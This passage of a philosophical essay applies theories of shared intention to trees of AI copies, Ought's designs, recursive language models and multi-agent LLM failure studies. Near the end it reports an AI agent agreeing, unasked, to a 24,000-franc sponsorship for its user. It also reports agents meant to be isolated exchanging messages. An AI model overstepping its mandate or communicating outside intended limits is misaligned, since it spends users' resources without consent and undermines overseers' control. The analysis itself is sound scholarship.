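As the Encyclopedia describes Gilbert's view, a joint commitment begins only when each person openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others, and nobody can cancel it alone. Each person then owes it to the others to do his part, so if Jack and Sue are out walking together and he strides ahead, she is entitled to complain.

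The root's question might count as an expression of readiness. The venue copy can express anything only through its answer, and it ends when it sends that answer. The joint commitment would therefore begin just as the work was over and one of the two parties had ended. To drop the task later, the root would need the agreement of a copy that no longer exists.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*, Gilbert requires expressed readiness only in basic cases, in which no earlier shared activity has given anybody authority. Friends who had chosen a captain together might therefore not need to express readiness again each time the captain gave an order. But Hugh did nothing together with anyone on Sunday.

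The copies' lack of choice about being in the tree matters less, since Gilbert thinks people can owe it to each other to do their parts even when some forced the others to join. Many philosophers find her rule that no one may withdraw without the others' agreement too strong. Relaxing the rule would let the root drop the task, but the child would still have no way to express readiness before doing its work.

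A copy could have Searle's we-intention much more easily than it could meet Bratman's conditions. For Searle, someone who acts with others has an intention of the form "we are doing this", and her intention to do her own part comes from it. The we-intention is a state of her mind alone, so she can intend that "we" push a stalled car even if the man beside her is only stretching his calves, or if she is hallucinating him.

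To show that ordinary individual intentions aren't enough for people to act together, Searle imagines business school graduates who believe in Adam Smith's invisible hand. Each intends to help humanity by pursuing his own interests, but they aren't acting together. A copy that answers its question in the belief that the tree will use the answer well is somewhat like one of these graduates, though it is trying to help directly rather than by pursuing its own interests.

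Hugh could get his copies past this point by resolving on Sunday to think of their work as something "we" do. The travel copy would then price flights as its part of "our" answering whatever the root was asked. All six copies could have this we-intention. But a copy could also have it if a user had typed its question and no other copy existed, so the intention doesn't connect the copies to each other. The Encyclopedia points out that people need more than we-intentions to share an intention, such as some agreement on how to do the task, and that Searle doesn't say what else they need.

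### A theory to live by

These accounts describe the same copies differently, and Butterfill thinks it is a mistake to expect one account to fit every case. He sorts theories of shared intention into three strategies:

- A single intention can belong to several people at once, much as siblings share a parent.
- People can make up a further thing that has its own intentions. Protesters who form a barrier make up something that can survive when one of them leaves and another steps in.
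- A shared intention can consist of ordinary attitudes of individuals, as it does for Bratman.

He thinks that each strategy can yield a consistent theory and that nobody has refuted any of the three. He argues that we need all of them because people can choose to live by a theory. Two people with a pile of dirty dishes could form the intentions Bratman describes, write them down and keep track of them, and eventually do all this without thinking. Or they could regard themselves as the two owners of one intention, or work out what they would prefer as a unit and each do their part of it. The theory they choose will shape some of what they think and do, so it is reasonable to accept that it could be true of them.

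Butterfill admits that two people who follow a theory together may already need a shared intention to do so. Hugh avoids this difficulty because he can choose a theory alone on Sunday, and every copy will remember the choice.

Butterfill accepts a theory that people live by, but only if there are no overriding reasons against it, "such as incoherence, ignorance or inertness". The copies have trouble with ignorance and inertness. If Hugh decided that his copies should act as parts of a larger agent, each copy would have to attribute the same preferences to the tree, rank the combinations of things the copies could do, and do its part in the best one. The copies would probably agree about the preferences, but the travel copy can't rank combinations of rooms, flights and dinners if it doesn't know that anyone is choosing a room or a dinner.

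Suppose instead that Hugh decides his copies should think of themselves as jointly holding one intention to answer the root's question. They can do this without knowing anything more, but the travel copy would still price its flights in exactly the same way.

Roth's theory would suit the copies better. A child that follows it treats its parent's question as settled, refers any doubt about the purpose back to the parent, and feels that guessing would let the parent down. It can do this with only the question in its workspace. In the Lisbon tree, five pairs of copies would then each share a different intention.

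## What changes when copies can message each other or share files

The workshop copies fail Bratman's conditions mainly because they can't see the rest of the tree and can't do anything after they answer. Christiano relaxed both limits in a variant called Strong HCH, in which copies can hold conversations and, on some descriptions, read and write a shared memory. He later used the plain name HCH for this version, though many readers still take HCH to mean the one-shot tree. Ought describes several such changes separately, so we can add them one at a time and rerun the budget clash, in which three sensible plans came to 33,000 euros but the user had 30,000.

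### Follow-up messages

In Ought's version, creating a copy and writing to it are separate steps. The root creates a copy that hasn't read anything and gets back a label for it, @1. It sends @1 the question about the room and receives an answer (the conference hotel, 12,000 euros) and a second label, @2, which refers to the copy as it is after answering. If the root writes to @2, it gets a reply and a third label, @3. The earlier versions stay as they were, and the root can write to each of them any number of times.

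When the three plans come to 33,000 euros, the root can tell @2 that they are 3,000 over budget and ask what could go. @2 still has the reasons for its plan. It replies that the 9,000-euro hotel has pillars in front of half the seats, but that the conference hotel costs only 10,000 without the technician. The meals copy drops a dinner, which brings its plan down to 5,800. With 14,000 for travel, the total is 29,800. In the one-shot tree, the root gave this job to a fresh copy, and the guests could end up behind the pillars because the copy that knew about them had ended.

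The root has clearly adjusted to the venue copy. Whether the venue copy has adjusted to the root depends on what we count as the copy. Version @2 hasn't changed, and it will recommend the technician again if the root asks it something else tomorrow. But @3 remembers recommending the technician, learning about the limit and changing its plan. Similarly, when Ben changes his mind on Tuesday, that doesn't alter Ben as he was on Monday. If we treat the line from @1 to @3 as one copy, that copy adjusted.

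Unlike Ana, the root can go back. If it dislikes the concession in @3, it can return to @2 ten times, rephrase the request each time, and keep the reply it likes best. None of the ten resulting copies will know about the others. Ana and Ben can't undo what they have already said to each other. If she could rewind him whenever he refused, it would be strange to call their talks bargaining. Hugh's copies mostly want the same things, so the root has little reason to abuse this power, but it alone decides which of the child's adjustments count.

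Messages also make persistence interdependence easier to achieve. The travel copy, @2, was always disposed to stop if the workshop was called off, and now the root can tell it when that happens. But @2 still doesn't *continue* to know that the root wants the trip, as Bratman's reply to Velleman requires, because it does nothing between messages. If the root gives up without writing, @2 stays willing to continue. A considerate root would send a last message. It could also write "I'm using your 10,000", and @2 would learn for the first time what became of its answer.

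If the workers were human, a different person would answer each message after reading the conversation so far, so the pillars would matter only if the first worker had written about them.

A copy can also include another copy's label in a message. Suppose the root gives the travel copy the meals copy's label. The travel copy asks whether the food plan includes breakfast. The meals copy says it does, the travel copy points out that the hotels also include breakfast, and the meals copy removes it from the food plan. The siblings now respond to each other, and each can take the other's plans into account in its own.

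However, only the copy that sends a message receives the new label. The travel copy therefore has the label for the version of the meals copy that dropped breakfast, while the root still has the label for the version that didn't. Unless the travel copy includes the new label in its answer to the root, the root will keep dealing with a meals copy that has no record of the travel copy.

### Letting a copy open the user's question

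Ought introduces pointers because some data, such as a list of a million items to sort, are too long for a copy to read in 15 minutes. The sender puts part of a message in square brackets, and the receiver sees only a marker, which it can open or pass on unread. For example, the root could ask the venue copy what to spend on a room for [the event the user describes]. The venue copy could open the marker and read that the event is a workshop for 40 people with a budget of 30,000 euros.

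A pointer to the user's question helps most with Bratman's first condition. A copy that has read the question can intend that the six copies answer *that* question correctly, which is far more definite than intending that they answer whatever the root was asked. Pointers also help with openness. Bratman's later wording requires only that the relevant facts be accessible, and a pointer that a copy could open at any moment seems accessible enough. But a copy that opens it learns nothing about its siblings' intentions, and it can't tell whether they have opened theirs.

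In the budget clash, each child would now know the limit but not what the others plan to spend. Three strangers would each guess a share, and the guesses might add up to too much. Hugh's copies can do better if each question also names the other two jobs. Each copy can work out how Hugh would divide 30,000 euros between a room, travel and food, and then take the share for its own job. If all three arrive at the same division of 10,000, 14,000 and 6,000, their plans fit together without any messages.

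The copies might not arrive at the same figures, since one that has spent five minutes on hotel prices may allot more to hotels. But this comes closer to Bratman's condition on meshing subplans than the root's fixed shares did, because the children know what the limits are for and choose them so that the plans fit. Mutual responsiveness is still missing, because if the only decent room costs 10,200 euros, the venue copy can't ask whether another copy has 200 to spare.

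### Workspaces that stay open

Follow-up messages and pointers both leave an answer fixed once a copy has sent it. Ought also considers keeping every workspace open. Each workspace begins with an empty answer, and workers visit it in turn, either making one small improvement or passing. When a worker changes an answer, the system copies the change into the parent's workspace and marks that workspace as stale, meaning another worker should look at it. When a worker edits a sub-question, the system does the same to the child's workspace.

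Once the three plans are in, the clash could run like this:

1. The root's workspace is stale. Rui opens it, sees 33,000 euros and edits the question about the room to ask for something cheaper.
2. The venue workspace is now stale. Sofia reads the note about the pillars, keeps the hotel, gives up the technician and changes the answer to 10,000.
3. Tomás opens the root's workspace, sees 31,000 and asks for a cheaper food plan.
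4. Another worker drops a dinner, which brings the food to 5,800.
5. A fifth worker sees 29,800 at the root and tells the user that the workshop fits the budget.

That takes at most 75 minutes of work. The venue plan and the total each changed because of the other. Information also passes both up and down the tree if somebody gives up. If the user cancels, a worker can change the sub-questions, and the system will mark the workspaces below as stale. If no room exists at any price, that news goes up the tree. Of all Ought's designs, this one comes closest to meeting the requirements of persistence interdependence.

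The participants have become harder to identify, though. No worker stayed for the whole exchange, and Sofia never saw the total. Only the text of the workspaces lasted, so the intentions lasted only if the workers treated that text as settling what to do, as the doctor on the night shift treats the chart. The siblings are also still connected only through the root. The travel plan stayed the same because others made savings, but the travel workspace doesn't record that.

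Someone or something also has to choose which workspace to work on next. A worker can't, because she sees only one. Ought thinks that looping through all of them may be enough in theory if we care only about eventually getting good answers. In a large tree, though, a worker could end up improving the menu for a workshop that the user cancelled long ago.

### Reading the ancestors' workspaces

Ought's command "reflect" turns the whole tree of workspaces into data that a copy can examine. It is meant to catch mistakes that no single copy can notice, such as the triple-counted YouTube views. If the data include the copy's ancestors, the copy can sometimes look something up instead of asking, such as which unit would suit its parent (Ought's example).

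Suppose the root writes all three questions before calling anyone, and the venue copy reflects. It finds the user's question, the limit, and the questions about travel and food. It now knows what J is and what its siblings are doing, so it can form an intention about the whole group that includes every member's job. The university copy that wanted to warn the user about a ban on large gatherings could also check whether the ban covers workshops.

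For the budget, reflection works best if the root calls the children one after another. Before it plans anything, the meals copy can then see that the room costs 12,000 euros and the travel 14,000, which leaves 4,000. But it can adjust only its own plan. Even if it sees that the room is extravagant, it can't tell the venue copy, which has already finished. Reflection therefore improves what a copy knows and intends, but it doesn't make responsiveness mutual. The venue copy also won't know that a later sibling has read its answer, unless Hugh decided on Sunday that his copies would always read their earlier siblings' answers.

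Reflection also changes the definition of HCH. In M(Q) = H(Q, M), the answer depends only on the question. With reflection, it also depends on where in the tree the question came up, so two copies with the same question can give different answers, and a saved answer may not suit the next asker. In a tree of a billion copies, no copy could read more than a tiny part of what "reflect" returns. It would have to hand the reading to further copies, and Ought suspects that a system able to do that well might already need the abilities that reflection is meant to provide.

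### Whom a copy should help

Ought's instruction to help whoever called you becomes unclear once a change can reach distant parts of the tree without passing through the parent. A file that every copy can write in causes this problem, but follow-up messages and pointers don't, since they only let a copy add something new and hand it to somebody. Suppose the three children share a budget file with "30,000" at the top, and the venue copy enters "room, 12,000". The travel copy, which never asked the venue copy for anything, reads this and settles for dawn flights. Finding the best room might help the root, while leaving more money would help the travel copy, and the instruction gives no way to weigh the two.

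An instruction to help make the workshop succeed is close to Bratman's first condition. With a shared file, the copies can come much closer to sharing an intention, and they also have more need of one, because the local rule no longer tells them what to write. This may be a good trade for a small group that understands its task. It is a worse one if somebody has to check the copies' work. An overseer can judge an answer by reading it next to its question, but to judge an entry in the shared file he has to think about everyone who might read it.

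A shared file also removes the filtering done by copies between the bottom of the tree and the root. In the ten-level tree, if each copy in between passed on half of the urgent messages it received, only about four of the thousand sent from the bottom would reach the root. If the root reads them in a shared file, it sees all thousand, including any true warnings, which are the reason to have the file.

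Ought has a tidier way to handle things that actually change, such as a conversation with a user. It uses a pointer that nobody can copy. A worker who passes the pointer to a child loses access to it, and each message uses up the pointer and returns a new one. If the budget file worked like this, only one copy at a time could change it, and every copy would know whose turn it was. But the venue copy would still spend its 12,000 first, and the meals copy would still get what was left.

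### Models that call themselves

Versions of most of these designs now exist as language-model systems. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes one in which a model calls itself to handle prompts longer than it can read at once. The system stores the prompt as a variable in a programming environment that stays open while the model works. The model writes code to look at parts of the prompt, and it can call a function that starts another instance with a new prompt. It continues until it answers, either in its own words or with the contents of a variable.

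According to *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an independent attempt to reproduce the results, the original experiments allowed one level of recursion by default, so the instances that the first one called were ordinary model calls with no environment of their own. The reproduction used two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. In some settings they overthought the task and made redundant sub-calls, which broke the format of their answers and used far more time and text.

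In the workshop, the root would keep the user's request in a variable, call three children and add up their prices in code, so it would at least get the sum right. The open environment stores the root's plan while it works, which helps the root to intend something in Bratman's sense. The children gain very little, because only the root can read the variable and each child sees only what the root puts in its prompt. The siblings' intentions don't interlock, and a child can't respond to anything after it answers.

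Two papers describe systems that match the one-shot tree even more closely. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the model writes special markers to open a call or return an answer. If a child never finishes, the answer to the whole computation is undefined, which addresses Richard_Kennaway's question about where the recursion stops. The experiments also limit the number of steps. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the calls as a stack of frames. The running instance sees only the top frame, works on its subproblem there and sends only the answer back to its parent, which is all a child in the Lisbon tree could do.

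### Lead agents and teams

Unlike Anthropic's research system, some designs let a lead agent, or supervisor, go back and forth with the agents under it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines a recorded run in which a supervisor tried to log in to a phone service through a separate phone agent. The phone agent had the required username format but didn't share it, and the supervisor didn't request it. The logins kept failing, and the task failed too.

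Unlike the one-shot tree, this design lets the supervisor send a second message and the phone agent answer it, and both are still available when something goes wrong. To meet Bratman's condition, though, each must also use the channel to keep the joint activity on course. A single question would have been enough to do that here.

Developers can also give a team of agents a common task list and let them write to each other directly. If the workshop were on such a list, all three agents would see the whole job and who had taken which part, so they could intend that the workshop succeed and avoid doing the same search twice. If the meals agent found 4,000 euros left, it could ask the venue agent to give up the technician. The venue agent could refuse and explain, or point out that the flights were expensive. If one agent crossed the workshop off the list, the others could stop. The design supports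 each of Bratman's conditions to some extent, though an agent still can't be sure the others have read the latest version of the list. Whether the agents meet any of the conditions depends on how they use the list and messages.

We also cannot always tell from a system's design which agents are in contact. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages.

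### How agents that can talk still fail

Cemri and colleagues collected records of 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks on coding, mathematics and general tasks. The systems they tested failed between 41 and 86.7 per cent of the time. Six experts read about 150 runs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 types of failure. Three annotators then refined the definitions until they largely agreed (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI's o1 language model labelled the full set, and its labels matched the human labels fairly well (a kappa of 0.77).

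The 14 kinds of failure fall into three categories, and their shares add up to about 100 per cent:

- System design accounts for about 44 per cent. It includes repeating steps, ignoring the task's requirements and not recognising that the task is finished.
- Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32 per cent.
- Poor checking of the result, or stopping too soon, accounts for about 24 per cent.

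The most common failure between agents, at 13.2 per cent of all failures, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which a single agent could produce on its own. The other failures between agents make up about 19 per cent. Those closest to a lack of mutual responsiveness are going ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking (6.8 per cent), ignoring what another agent said (1.9) and withholding crucial information (0.85), which together make up less than a tenth of all failures. But some of the repeated steps and missed requirements may also come from agents misunderstanding each other, since Cemri and colleagues note that failures that look alike can have different causes.

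They found these problems even among agents that used the same framework and wrote to each other in plain language. They conclude that better message formats won't be enough, because the agents fail to work out what the others need to know. Changing how the agents were organised did help. In ChatDev, one of the systems, the agent playing a product officer sometimes ended a conversation before the agent playing the chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the last word raised task success by 9.4 per cent, rather as Shapiro's sailors did better once they had a captain. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old, so these percentages may not describe current systems.

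*ToMAS* (2026), a small benchmark built from failures of this kind, reports that agents often fail to combine what they know even when they receive each other's messages. It also cites evidence that a simpler system generally does as well or better for the same cost.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates in which agents answered a question, read each other's answers and answered again. The agents were open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters. Of the 3,543 debates that ended with a wrong answer, they analysed the 3,211 that went beyond one round. In 94.9 per cent of these, the agents failed to recover from an error or use a correction, and in 83.4 per cent they had a problem with how they reached agreement, such as agreeing too early.

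The 94.9 per cent is unsurprising, because a debate that ends wrongly has, almost by definition, not recovered. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. Mistakes in reasoning were equally common in both groups, at 35 per cent, and 91.2 per cent of the successful debates contained some error. But the agents stuck to a wrong framing of the problem in 60 per cent of the failed debates and 8 per cent of the successful ones. Many of the failures appeared in the second round, just after the agents had first read each other's answers.

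These agents adjusted to one another, and in some debates an agent with the right answer gave it up because the others disagreed. Bratman requires adjustment that keeps the joint activity on course. An agent that follows the majority whether or not the majority is right is only adjusting to its neighbours. Raising the number of agents from three to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Some reasoning errors became rarer, but the group more often suppressed a correct minority answer.

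The most relevant result for copies is that teams in which every agent runs the same model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more failures to recover. Pitre and colleagues suggest that such agents coordinate easily but share blind spots. Hugh's copies would probably divide 30,000 euros in the same proportions without discussing it, and if Hugh had forgotten that the guests need a taxi from the airport, they would probably all forget it too.

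### What behaviour can show

Suppose a team of agents exchanges some messages about the technician and sends the user a good plan for a 29,800-euro workshop. This is good evidence that something in the team coordinated the agents' actions, coordinated their plans, and gave them a way to settle disagreements, which are the three jobs Bratman gives to a shared intention. It is weaker evidence about what did those jobs. The agents may have had interlocking intentions, a lead agent may have divided the work sensibly, or copies of one model may each have done the obvious thing.

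Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses Bratman's conditions to help courts decide who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. Yao says that agents working with people create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. They change their output after feedback, break a user's goal into steps and keep track of a long exchange, but they have no commitments and can't take part in common knowledge. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and overnight it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The agent had coordinated with him well enough until then, but a partner would have asked him before agreeing.

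The case is a fair warning, but "functional illusion" fits awkwardly with Bratman's theory, on which a state that played the full role of an intention would be an intention. Yao supports the general claim that AI systems lack these attitudes with a 2004 reference, published long before any of these agents existed. The better argument is that the agents' states play only part of the role of an intention. A state that helps an agent break a goal into steps but doesn't stop it from committing money it was never asked to spend isn't doing everything a plan to arrange a few meetings should do.

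Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that we don't observe agency directly but infer it from how coherent behaviour is over time, including how a system responds to failure and whether it stays within its limits. The same seems true of people. Ana can't see Ben's intention, and she relies on what he does when something goes wrong. So the right behaviour can be evidence of the attitudes too.

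A finished budget is a poor test of shared intention, since so many arrangements would produce it. We could instead disturb the team while it works, by telling only the travel agent that the workshop is off and seeing whether the others hear about it. If they do, that counts in favour of a shared intention, though a program that forwards every change would also pass. A situation that nobody wrote a rule for would be a better test. Say the travel agent notices while booking flights that three guests use wheelchairs, and the venue agent has just reported a fine room on the second floor of a building without a lift. If the travel agent warns the venue agent, even though its own task is only flights and beds, the simplest explanation is probably that it is working towards the whole workshop and not just its own part. A helpful agent that cared nothing for this workshop in particular might also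 send one, so the warning wouldn't be conclusive, but it would be better evidence than the total of 29,800 euros.
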